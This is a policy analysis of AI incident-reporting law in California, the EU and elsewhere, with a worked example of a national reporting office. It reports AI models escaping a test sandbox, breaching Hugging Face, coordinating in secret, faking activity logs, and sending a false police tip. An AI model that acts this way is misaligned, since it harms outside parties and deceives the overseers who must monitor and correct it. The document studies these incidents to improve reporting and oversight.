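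Other US disclosure laws apply to AI companies only when an incident causes the kind of harm they address. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data leaks. Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if there was no data breach, effect on investors or harm to consumers.

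### When the clock starts

A reporting deadline depends heavily on the event that starts the count. The false murder tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police has three relevant dates, which ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives:

- **18 July 2026:** the model submitted the tip, at 11:27 p.m.
- **28 September:** Anthropic discovered it.
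- **7 October:** Anthropic notified the police.

The police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police, 81 days in total.

If the tip had been reportable, Anthropic would have met a deadline of 15 days from discovery, as under SB 53, with six days to spare, but would have missed a 72-hour deadline by six days. Neither deadline would have shortened the first 72 days, because both run from discovery. A company that monitors its models poorly may discover few incidents, and the deadline never starts for those it misses.

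None of the state laws would have required a report, because the tip injured nobody and the model wasn't deceiving Anthropic. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached a homicide investigator. If it had, detectives could have spent the summer looking for a witness who didn't exist, and when Anthropic discovered the tip would have mattered much more than how many days it then took to report it.

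If the reporting deadline ran from when an incident occurred, a developer would sometimes be in breach before it knew about the incident. Lawmakers could instead keep counting from discovery and separately require developers to look for incidents. A report that gives the dates of the incident, its discovery and the report itself would at least let an official see whether the company was slow to notice the incident or to report it.

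### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had detected and shut down the intrusion without knowing whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

OpenAI was internally testing how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they expected to find the test answers there. Nobody had told them to attack a real company. At least two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports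 more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, and says it was unclear at the time whether the intruders had taken customer or partner data.

In late August, METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, published an investigation with further details. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs.

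OpenAI voluntarily gave these investigators access, and it limited what they could study. They looked at 18 days in June and July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it had responded.

### Was it reportable in California?

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable."

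Snow was clearly right about three of the four triggers. Two of them, unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control, require a death or injury. Nobody was hurt, so neither was met, even though OpenAI had lost control of its models for a time.

The breach does not meet the trigger for catastrophic harm because of its scale. SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk includes a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and one that evades its developer's control. The breach was arguably an example of both, but there is no sign that the harm came close to the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

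The remaining trigger is the one lawyers dispute. It has three parts, and an event must satisfy all of them.

**Deception.** The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it was uncertain whether this had happened, because the models might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and nothing public at the time showed that they had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood have since published findings about faked logs and secret messages that make deception much easier to argue. Snow testified about two weeks before those findings were published.

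**Outside a test for deception.** The event must have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, since "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer and OpenAI was testing for hacking. Arnold and Llerena also think this condition is arguably met, because the test was meant to measure hacking on specific tasks in a controlled environment, and OpenAI had apparently not planned for an attack on a real company.

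The event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest part to satisfy. The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of mass casualties, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk a little. A lawyer arguing that the breach meets the requirement could reply that hundreds of agents had worked together to attack a company without being instructed to, and that the same behaviour directed at a hospital network or a power company could be catastrophic.

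A cautious lawyer could reasonably have advised OpenAI to report, based on the evidence available since August. But the state's reading is also defensible, mainly because of the third part, and no court has settled the question.

Arnold and Llerena have a more basic objection to the clause. To know whether it must report, a company has to work out whether its model was really deceptive and whether the event shows a greater risk of catastrophe, which are questions a report is supposed to help answer. The company also makes the first judgement itself, so if it honestly but wrongly decides that it doesn't have to report, the state has nothing to review.

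Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believes his broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." If the Office of Emergency Services has received no reports, that could mean that nothing reportable has happened or that companies aren't reporting incidents.

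### Why the EU's rules covered it

Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the breach was reportable under the AI Act, and notes that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office.

The EU code has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which expressly includes cyberattacks and has a five-day reporting deadline. An incident can fall into this category even if nobody is injured, and nobody has to decide whether the models were deceptive or whether the event made a catastrophe more likely. OpenAI has signed the code, and its models broke into the live systems of a company that many other developers depend on.

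The case is less obvious under the Act's own definition, which doesn't mention cybersecurity. A regulator would have to show, for example, serious harm to property or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as data protection laws. It would help to know what the models took.

The start of the five days is also uncertain. They run from when OpenAI became aware that its models were involved, which seems to have been shortly before 21 July. If someone at the company had already connected the earlier irregular activity to an outside break-in, the deadline would have been earlier. The METR and Redwood investigation can't settle this, because OpenAI asked the investigators to leave out its response.

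Herbosch warns that future incidents may not be reportable. Those involving only unreleased models might not be, because the Act's duties fall on companies that place models on the EU market. GPT-5.6 Sol was apparently already a product, but if the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a better argument that the duty didn't apply. Exempting such incidents would be odd, since developers often test their most capable models for months before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the versions customers use.

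### OpenAI's request to strengthen the law

On 21 August 2026, a month after its disclosure, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, a law it had not supported until Newsom signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents, and strengthen cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

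A duty to monitor would address the stage at which Anthropic lost most of its time in the Philadelphia case. But OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face breach fits this definition well, but the false police tip and the visa applications don't, because the models sent them through forms open to anyone. The definition probably wouldn't cover an incident that OpenAI disclosed the day before it acknowledged the Hugging Face breach either, in which an unreleased model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

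Critics suspected that the request served OpenAI's own interests. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra costs could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. OpenAI itself had warned Newsom a year earlier that large firms can absorb compliance costs that small ones often can't. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary, and didn't think this contradicted his point about the moat.

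The moat argument would be stronger if California applied SB 53's rules to much smaller developers. A company that trains a model above the law's present threshold already spends a great deal on computing, so the cost of monitoring is unlikely to put it out of business.

The Next Web also quotes a more cynical reading by Pranav Dixit of Business Insider, in which OpenAI advertises how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then takes credit for slowing them down. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of OpenAI's regular critics, found its account of its support for SB 53 "a little funny" but welcomed the specific request. He thought it was useful for OpenAI to tell policymakers that a model can be dangerous before its release, because the idea is still new to many of them.

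The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and by early December the state had not changed SB 53's four triggers. Newsom signed two AI bills on 9 September, but Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes them as rules for organisations that verify and audit AI systems. Nine days later he ordered state agencies to recommend how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026).

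The agencies' recommendations, which appeared on 18 November, include wider incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would have to turn these proposals into law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly.

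### Who falls outside these laws

The state laws apply only to developers of frontier models, which leaves out most companies that build AI systems and nearly all companies that use them.

**Small developers.** SB 53 encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving less powerful models but doesn't require it, so a start-up that trains a modest model has no duty to report, however much harm the model does. A start-up that downloads a very powerful open-weight model and retrains it slightly is probably exempt too, because the law defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or plans to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. California's legislature acknowledged this gap in the law's findings, writing that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that this might require further legislation.

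The exemption spares small companies paperwork, and it made more sense when dangerous abilities required enormous training runs. Matias and Zhang argue that a threshold based on computing power can't account for AI agents. What an agent can do depends partly on its tools, its autonomy and where it is used. For example, a fairly weak model with access to a company's bank account can do more damage than a much stronger one that can only chat.

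**Deployers.** A hospital, bank or employer that only uses someone else's system has no duty to report under the three state laws, even if it is the first to see the harm. If a bank's AI agent sends customers' money to the wrong accounts, the bank may have to answer to financial regulators, but it doesn't have to tell the office that collects AI incident reports. The model's developer might never hear about it. The EU's rules for high-risk systems, once they apply, will require deployers to inform both the developer and the regulator of serious incidents.

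These laws don't require the victims of an incident to report it either. Hugging Face chose to announce the breach, and if it had quietly repaired its systems, OpenAI might have been the only company able to tell the public.

The developer of an open-weight model can report only the incidents it learns of, and people who run copies on their own computers have no duty to tell anyone about incidents. Matias and Zhang therefore argue that incident reporting should cover the whole chain of companies and people who deploy a model.

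In a June 2026 experiment, University of Toronto researchers used publicly available AI models to power a *worm*, a program that copies itself from one device to another. The worm adapted its strategy as it spread. If a criminal released something similar, the companies whose computers it infected might have to report a data breach. They could do so without learning that an AI model was involved, and the criminal would be unlikely to report it.

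## How a national system handles a report

Most laws on AI incidents specify who must report and by when, but are much vaguer about what officials should do with the report. In established safety fields, according to Wei and Heim, a report leads to investigation, classification and analysis, and then to changes whose effects are monitored. They consider this cycle immature in AI, so the example below uses an invented office and incident to show how the steps could work.

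Suppose a country has a national AI incident office, and a bank there uses an AI agent to manage small loans. The agent reads customers' transactions, approves or refuses loans, and can freeze an account if it detects possible fraud. A software company built the agent on a general-purpose model from a large AI developer. Early on Monday 2 March, the agent wrongly freezes 4,000 accounts, and their owners can't withdraw money or pay bills. Customers start phoning at 7:30 a.m., managers switch the agent off at 11 a.m., and staff reopen the last account on Wednesday.

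### Sending the report

The bank has to decide whether to report the incident and to whom. Three companies were involved, and each could assume that another will report it. The bank didn't write the software, the software company doesn't deal with the customers, and the model's developer may not know that the bank uses its model. A national system therefore needs a rule about who reports first. The deployer, here the bank, is the natural choice because it sees the harm first.

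US officials haven't settled how to divide responsibilities between developers, deployers and users. In May 2026 the standards agency NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents, with more than 400 participants, and in November it published the findings as Internal Report 8621. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the NIST bulletin announcing that report, lists this division as an area for future work.

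Customers can report too, but few will think of contacting the government. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. Most of the 4,000 customers will complain only to the bank. If the bank has no duty or easy way to pass their complaints on, the office may learn about the freeze from a newspaper or not learn of it at all.

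The bank sends a short report on Tuesday and a full one eight weeks later. Wei and Heim think this phased approach may suit severe AI incidents, because officials can decide early whether to step in while the company keeps investigating. In its slides for the NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body, warned against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. Phased reporting mostly addresses that concern, provided officials don't punish a company for honest mistakes in the first report.

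### What the report should contain

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET recommends that every report include a standard set of information, adjusted for each sector. The table shows a plausible standard set for the bank's case.

| Field | First report, 3 March | Final report, 30 April |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | The bank, with a named contact | The bank and the software company |
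| Dates | Freezes began on 2 March at 1:40 a.m.; the bank discovered them at 7:30 a.m. | Adds that a safety setting disappeared on 14 January |
| Event | The agent froze about 4,000 accounts for suspected fraud | The agent mistook wages from a renamed payroll company for a fraud ring |
| Harm | Customers can't use their money; missed payments unknown | 310 customers missed a rent or loan payment |
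| AI system | Product name and version | Adds the underlying model, which changed on 1 March |
| Limits on the agent | Staff must approve freezes beyond 50 an hour | The setting that enforced this limit was missing |
| Causes | Unknown | New model, missing setting, no test with a renamed payer |
| Response | Agent off; staff reopening accounts | Setting restored, fees refunded, test added |
| Evidence kept | Activity logs, settings, account data | Adds both versions of the model, which its developer holds |
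| Others at risk | Unknown | 11 other banks use the software |

The bank would have most of the information for the first report within a day. The report is still much fuller than the one California's SB 53 requires from a frontier developer. Under that law, the developer could leave out the model version, the number of people harmed and the evidence it had kept.

A bank might also have to give the value of the blocked payments, while a hospital would describe the patient's condition. If each sector designed its whole form separately, nobody could add up the results. CSET found this problem in US healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare.

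### Checking, rating and routing

An intake officer at the national office first checks whether the report is genuine, whether it concerns an AI system and whether someone has already reported the same incident. By Thursday the office has 62 reports about the freeze, from the bank, the software company and 60 customers. The officer merges them into one record but keeps the details of each, because a customer may know something the bank doesn't, such as that the freeze stopped her from buying medicine. Without this check, the office might count one incident as 62, or send every bank in the country a warning based on a hoax.

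The officer also sets aside ordinary complaints, such as one from a man annoyed that the agent refused him a loan he couldn't afford. Wei and Heim warn that product complaints can overwhelm a system meant for safety problems. But the officer shouldn't delete these complaints, since 200 similar refusals could be evidence of discrimination.

Next, an analyst rates how severe the incident is. The harm so far is moderate, because the bank can reopen the accounts and refund the fees. But the analyst phones the software company, learns that 11 other banks use the same agent, and raises the rating to "serious". If the office rated only the harm already done, the case would wait in a queue while the other banks kept using the agent.

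National systems in other industries tend to focus on incidents that are severe, point to greater risks or have lessons for a whole industry, and leave the rest to local or specialised systems. The bank's case qualifies mainly because other banks could learn from it. A bug in software that only one bank used could be left to that bank's regulator.

The officer then decides which authorities should receive the report. The financial regulator takes the lead because it can give the bank orders. The data protection authority gets a copy because software used people's personal data to make decisions about them. A week later the equality body gets one too, after an analyst notices that the renamed payroll company mostly pays agency cleaners, many of them migrants.

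That last referral would be easy to miss. Wei and Heim found that most reporting systems don't handle both safety incidents and violations of rights, although one event can be both. If the office didn't route reports, the bank's report would stay with AI specialists who have no power over banks, or the bank would have to work out which regulators to tell.

### Keeping evidence and finding the cause

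The office tells all three companies on Tuesday to preserve their records. It would be better if the law already required this, because a company that deletes its logs after 24 hours will have lost some of them by then. The investigators need the agent's instructions and settings, the transactions it read, a log of its actions, and the exact version of the model. If the developer has deleted that version, the investigators can read what the agent did but can't run the agent again.

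They will want to run it many times, because AI agents can behave differently on identical inputs and a single run of each model could easily mislead them. If the new model freezes a typical account from the list in 70 of 100 runs and the old model does so in 4 of 100, that is good evidence that the new model contributed.

Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) notes in its incident response guidance that people often can't observe an AI system's reasons for a decision. An organisation may then be unable to tell how far an incident extends, and shut down more than it needs to. For example, a bank without logs couldn't tell the 4,000 wrongly frozen accounts from the fraudulent ones. It would have to either reopen all the frozen accounts or keep innocent customers waiting while staff checked each one by hand.

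Companies may also avoid creating evidence. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms keep less documentation if they fear it will end up in court. An order to preserve records doesn't help if nobody made them, so the rules have to specify what companies must record.

The office must also decide who investigates. For a moderate incident, the bank and the software company could do the work and the financial regulator could review it. If people had died, or if the companies blamed each other, an independent team would be more convincing. CSET recommends a permanent investigation agency for significant AI incidents, similar to the boards that investigate transport accidents. According to Wei and Heim, the US National Transportation Safety Board has no regulatory power and lets outside experts and the parties take part in its investigations. They say this has made the investigations more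 collaborative, partly because companies want access to the findings.

An investigator in the bank's case would keep asking why. The agent froze the accounts because thousands of people received money from an unfamiliar payer on the same morning. It treated this as suspicious because the new model was more cautious than the old one. Nobody noticed the change in testing because no test included a renamed payer. The agent was able to freeze 4,000 accounts instead of stopping at 50 because an upgrade in January had deleted the approval setting. Without an investigation, the bank would probably have blamed the payroll company for changing its name.

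A new AI investigation agency would have to develop much of its own method. Wei and Heim note that the field has no agreed way to classify incidents, investigate them, or evaluate the fixes.

### Fixing the problem and telling others

The software company restores the approval setting and adds a test with a renamed payer. The bank refunds fees and writes to landlords on behalf of the 310 customers who missed a payment. If either refuses, the financial regulator can order the bank to stop using the agent. The national office checks in June that the setting still works, since the next upgrade could delete it again.

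They could also retrain the model to be less wary, but the approval setting is more reliable because it works however the model behaves. Wei and Heim explain that developers can patch a security flaw, but AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to remove from the model itself. A retrained model might freeze a typical account in five of 100 runs instead of 70, but across many thousands of accounts that would still leave a lot of people without their money.

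An analyst writes the database entry and chooses its categories: finance, AI agent, wrong decision, recent model change, missing human approval. She removes customers' names and anything that would help a fraudster. The categories matter because a related case may look quite different. A year later, another analyst studying an agent that cancelled hospital appointments could search for "recent model change" and find the entry on the frozen accounts, rather than having to rely on a colleague's memory.

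The office should alert other firms without waiting for the investigation or the database entry. On Wednesday 4 March it tells the other 11 banks to check their approval settings, and two find that theirs have disappeared too. The office and the financial regulator decide together how much to reveal. Details of a safety hazard help others avoid it, but they can also help an attacker if they reveal a security weakness. The banks therefore get the technical details, while the public learns only that an agent froze accounts by mistake and that banks are checking their software.

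If the office sent no alert, the other banks might never hear about the problem. Wei and Heim cite product manufacturers that used confidential settlements and court orders to keep defects from the public. The bank could similarly pay its angriest customers to keep quiet.

Finally, the office's statisticians decide how to count the case in the annual figures. It could count as one incident, 62 reports, 4,000 frozen accounts or 310 missed payments. They should publish each number with its definition, and also estimate how many banks use AI agents. A rise from 10 to 40 reports from banks in the year that reporting becomes compulsory doesn't necessarily mean the technology has become more dangerous. But if the office publishes nothing, legislators will form their views from whichever case made the most news.

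### Seven design choices

An actual office could differ from this one in several ways. Wei and Heim divide the choices into seven dimensions.

A system can aim at safety learning or at accountability. If the bank's report went to an office focused only on learning, it would lead to the alert and the new test. If the office also sought accountability, the report might lead to a fine as well.

Reports can come from companies, employees, users, victims or outsiders, and can go to a regulator, another government body, a company or a private group. A regulator can act on a report, but Wei and Heim warn that it may avoid seeking reports that would embarrass it. For example, a financial regulator that had praised a bank's new AI agent might not want reports of incidents involving the agent.

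**Type of incident.** AI incidents can be classed as safety, security or rights incidents. The EU's reporting rules cover both safety and rights incidents. China's 2023 rules on generative AI focus instead on "illegal content", which companies must report to the government. Companies must also give users a way to report problems.

**Stage of harm.** A system can accept reports of hazards, situations, near misses or actual harm. The missing approval setting was a hazard from 14 January, and reporting it then could have prevented everything that followed.

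Reporting can be voluntary or compulsory. A compulsory system needs to define precisely what must be reported, because companies look for exceptions. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their laws on reporting data breaches, and companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had stolen the key along with the data. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. A duty to report only "fully automated" decisions would have a similar weakness, since a bank could avoid it by having a clerk click "approve" on every account freeze.

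A report can be open, confidential (the office knows the sender but keeps the name private) or anonymous. The choice matters most to individuals, such as a bank employee who noticed the missing setting in February. In most compulsory systems, companies report openly or confidentially.

The body that receives a report can follow up by sharing the information with other authorities or firms, disclosing it to the public, carrying out an audit or taking regulatory action. The office in the example does several of these, which is one reason it needs a financial regulator alongside it.

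### Four ways to organise a national system

These choices produce very different systems. The table compares four and leaves out anonymity, which depends more on who is reporting than on how the government organises its offices.

| | Central hub | Federated system | National security system | Sharing among companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Either | Mainly learning | Protecting national security | Learning and prevention |
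| Senders and receivers | Anyone, to one office that forwards reports | Companies, individuals and the public, to independent bodies with common rules | Frontier AI companies, to a government agency | Developers, to one another |
| What they report | Any kind of incident | Incidents in all sectors | Events that weaken a company's safety claims | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous abilities |
| Enforcement | Either | Compulsory for some incidents, voluntary for others | Compulsory, within 24 hours of discovery | Voluntary |
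| Follow-up | By the authority that receives the forwarded report | An independent agency investigates significant incidents | Emergency containment, then investigation | Each company acts on what it learns |

A national system could use a central hub, as the US Coast Guard's National Response Center does outside AI. People report pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea to the centre, which passes each report to the right agency. A hub like this would suit the bank's customers, who can't be expected to know which authority handles a mistake by an AI agent. But its staff would have to understand fields as different as lending and medicine. The hub also adds a step, and could delay reports if it is badly run.

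**The federated system.** CSET proposes that a central authority set minimum requirements and that other agencies or private bodies adapt them to their sectors. The bank would report to its usual financial regulator, which understands banks, but would use the same basic form as a hospital. CSET warned about inconsistent rules before US states passed their reporting laws, and the warning has held up. US cybersecurity has had a similar problem. By 2023, 22 federal agencies had at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicated others.

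The common form probably matters more than the choice between a hub and a federation, because it lets regulators combine their records even if each runs its own system. A hub without the form would still receive 62 reports that an analyst has to decipher one at a time.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that companies write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system publicly, with claims about why the system is safe enough. An incident is any event that weakens one of those claims. Suppose a company claims its model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, and a researcher then gets usable instructions from it. The company would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering this, even though nobody has been hurt. The agency could coordinate an emergency response and demand information about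 the cause.

This definition doesn't require proof of harm. It uses the company's own promises as the standard, which, as with SB 53, gives the company a reason to promise as little as possible. The agency also wouldn't hear about the 4,000 frozen accounts, because they don't threaten national security. A country with only this system would have detailed information on a few frightening cases but would know little about the failures that most people experience.

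The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and meant for learning, from incident reporting, which formally notifies an authority after something has gone wrong. Companies use its channels to share information about vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal models, and dangerous abilities such as skill at hacking. The FMF takes no part in compulsory reporting.

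If the model's developer learned why its new version was so suspicious of unfamiliar payers, it could warn its competitors much faster through a channel like this than through a government. But the bank and its customers would be left out because they aren't frontier developers. FMF also advises against rules that would let sharing information accidentally trigger a duty to report. The advice is reasonable, because companies would stop sharing under such rules, but it also suits FMF's members, which would rather tell each other about a problem than tell a regulator. Sharing among developers therefore works better as an addition to a national system than as a substitute for one.

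### What US agencies ask of developers

A national office depends on the work companies do before they report. The voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents with little human supervision, although the agencies say parts of it may apply to deployers.

To prepare, companies should define what counts as an incident or a near miss, decide how to score its severity, and create a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them. They should also rehearse their response, including the reporting. Until there is a common severity scale, one company could score the submission of 20 visa applications as trivial and another as serious, so a national office would have to rate each case again.

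When an incident occurs, the fifth practice is to collect, retain and analyse evidence, and the sixth is to stop the unwanted activity. Both belong to the same stage of the response and can conflict. If the bank's staff delete the running agent on Monday morning, they stop the freezes but may destroy the best record of why it acted. A company that has rehearsed its response is more likely to save a copy first.

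None of the three reporting practices replaces the others. A company that has published a blog post may not have told the owner of the server its agent broke into, and one that has told the government may still owe the public an explanation.

The agencies haven't described control incidents consistently. NSA's press release about the guidance (2026) describes them as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, but the guidance itself also covers incidents that affect nobody outside the company. If an agent disabled its own monitoring during a test and engineers caught it an hour later, a company that had read only the press release might think it had nothing to report.

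NIST is still working on broader advice. *AI Incident Management*, NIST's slides for the May workshop, describes two planned projects. One would update existing cybersecurity guidance to cover attacks on AI, and the other would cover misuse and malfunction, particularly where they harm national security or public safety. The 4,000 frozen accounts would barely fall within the second project, if at all. After the workshop, NIST also listed monitoring, evidence collection and the sharing of incident information as areas for future work. An office would need to have these working before its first serious case.

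### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI makes seven recommendations for frontier AI in its September 2026 policy brief on US state and EU rules. Several are direct responses to the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

Governments should widen the duty to report to include near misses and incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. A developer would then have to report an agent that tried to break into a company and failed, even if the agent ran on a model that the public couldn't buy. The change covering training, testing and internal use is easier to write into law, because a company knows whether it was testing a model. Near misses need a careful definition, because a capable agent in a security test may attempt hundreds of forbidden actions a day.

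Three more recommendations are about finding out what happened. GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It says the voluntary investigation of the Hugging Face breach produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because its scope was limited. The EU's rules wouldn't have filled this gap, because they don't require an independent external investigation even when a company reports an incident. Someone would still have to decide what "sufficiently serious" means and who pays the investigators.

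GovAI also recommends more reliable *attribution*, the ability to tell whose agent did something. This would have helped Hugging Face, which at first didn't know whose agent had broken in. Each agent's internet traffic could carry a label that can be traced to its developer. But an agent trying to hide might remove the label, so developers would also need their own records of where their agents had been.

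Governments should also specify which data frontier developers must preserve. This is probably the least controversial of the seven recommendations, since it doesn't require anyone to agree on what an incident is. The main drawback is the cost of storage, but there is also some risk to the privacy of users whose conversations are logged.

Another recommendation would require developers to plan, after an investigation, how to fix the failure. Someone would check that they had done it, and the lessons would go to the rest of the industry. At present, a developer can report to the EU without its competitors learning anything, because the rules don't require developers to share lessons routinely. In the bank's case, two other banks would therefore go on using an agent with no limit on how many accounts it could freeze.

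The remaining recommendation is to pilot *safe harbours*, legal promises that a good-faith report will not be used against the company that sends it, or will be used only in limited ways. GovAI proposes them to encourage early and candid reports. Such a promise might protect a report like the bank's first one, which the bank sent when it knew that 4,000 customers couldn't reach their money but didn't yet know whether the mistake was its own.

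## Whether reporting should be compulsory, confidential or free of blame

A safe harbour only limits what an authority may do with the reports it receives. A government must also decide whether companies have to report and who may read their reports. It can combine these choices in any way, though people often assume that a compulsory system must be public and punitive, and a voluntary one confidential and free of blame. A government could require the bank in the earlier example to report that its AI agent froze 4,000 accounts, keep the bank's name private, and still fine it.

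### Compulsory or voluntary

The argument for compulsion goes like this:

1. Companies know about incidents that nobody else can see.
2. Reporting an incident costs a company more than it gains, because most of the benefit goes to others.
3. If companies can choose, they will therefore stay silent, especially about the incidents that would hurt them most.
4. A legal duty, with a penalty for silence, will make them report.

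Companies sometimes don't know about an incident either. Anthropic took 72 days to notice that its model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, and no penalty for failing to report could have produced a report in that time. Knowledge of incidents is also scattered among the people in an organisation. Wald and Shojania's *Incident Reporting* describes a study in which researchers asked hospital doctors about things that had gone wrong and compared their answers with the hospital's incident reports. Of 168 events, only one appeared in both. A supporter of compulsory reporting can accept this and add a duty to monitor. The argument for it only requires that companies know about some incidents that outsiders can't see, which is hard to dispute.

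It is less clear that reporting hurts a company more than it helps. Anthropic itself told the State Department about the visa applications, and a company may hope that regulators and customers will be more lenient if it discloses an incident first. But nobody can count the incidents that companies kept to themselves. OpenAI identified itself five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, so we can learn little from that episode about what a company does when no victim has noticed anything.

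Critics of compulsory reporting mostly dispute the last step. They expect compelled reports to be late, thin and written by lawyers. Wei and Heim describe a good example from the car industry. When US rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects manufacturers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed, gave misleading answers and insisted that the problems had nothing to do with safety. One of them later voluntarily recalled vehicles for the same problems that investigators had raised.

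A precise form with a deadline would probably have worked better than the vague rules for facts such as dates and version numbers, as critics of those rules usually argue. But a law can't easily compel an engineer to volunteer her suspicion that the company rushed the launch.

Medicine has tried both compulsory and voluntary reporting. Where health workers report the side effects of drugs voluntarily, most go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review article, cites under-reporting as high as 94%, measured against what researchers found by monitoring patients. Even for toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away, Canada's national programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes.

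Legal duties to report haven't solved under-reporting. Health professionals in Sweden and France must report side effects, but *Attitudes among healthcare professionals to the reporting of adverse drug reactions* calls the effect of this duty on under-reporting controversial. *Adverse Drug Reactions in a Tertiary Care Emergency Medicine Ward* cites a study of five Swedish hospitals in which staff reported 14% of serious reactions. Unlike the other Nordic countries, Finland leaves reporting entirely voluntary, and Sandberg, Salminen and colleagues (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, write that research in the other countries hasn't found a definitive solution either. These studies cover different drugs and use different methods, so the difference between Canada's 4% and Sweden's 14% doesn't measure the effect of a law. But they suggest that a country can make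 reporting compulsory and still miss most serious reactions.

One reason is that a doctor has to suspect the drug before the duty to report can have any effect. All reporting depends on someone deciding that what they saw counts. Barach and Small, in *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps*, reviewed reporting systems in aviation, nuclear power and other industries and concluded that all reporting is voluntary to some extent.

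Compulsory reporting seems to work better when organisations have to report unmistakable events. The organisation that accredits US hospitals set up a voluntary database of the most serious events, such as operations on the wrong part of the body, and collected 1,152 in six years. Wald and Shojania compared this with New York State's compulsory system and concluded that the true number was at least 20 times as high. Similarly, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in a central US Food and Drug Administration database come from manufacturers that are required to submit them.

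A well-designed voluntary system can still do better than a badly designed one. Australian anaesthetists set up an anonymous scheme at 90 hospitals and practices, and over a similar period it received more reports than the American database did from several thousand hospitals. The Australian participants had chosen to join, and anaesthetists were already unusually interested in safety, so the design can't explain the whole difference.

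### Near misses

A different problem with a duty to report near misses is that there may be far too many of them. A nurse who picks up the wrong bag of fluid, notices and puts it back has had a near miss. One nurse quoted in *Fix and forget or fix and report* said that staff "would drown in paperwork" if they reported every such case. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* surveyed 2,200 operating-room nurses in China. Of the 1,551 who had seen at least one near miss in the past year, only 31% had formally reported one.

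The number of near misses an AI incident office should expect is much less certain than the literature suggests. Wei and Heim support near-miss reporting with two figures from medicine, neither of which quite matches its source. They write that in one hospital study 82% of incidents did no harm, 18% did minor harm and under 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harm.

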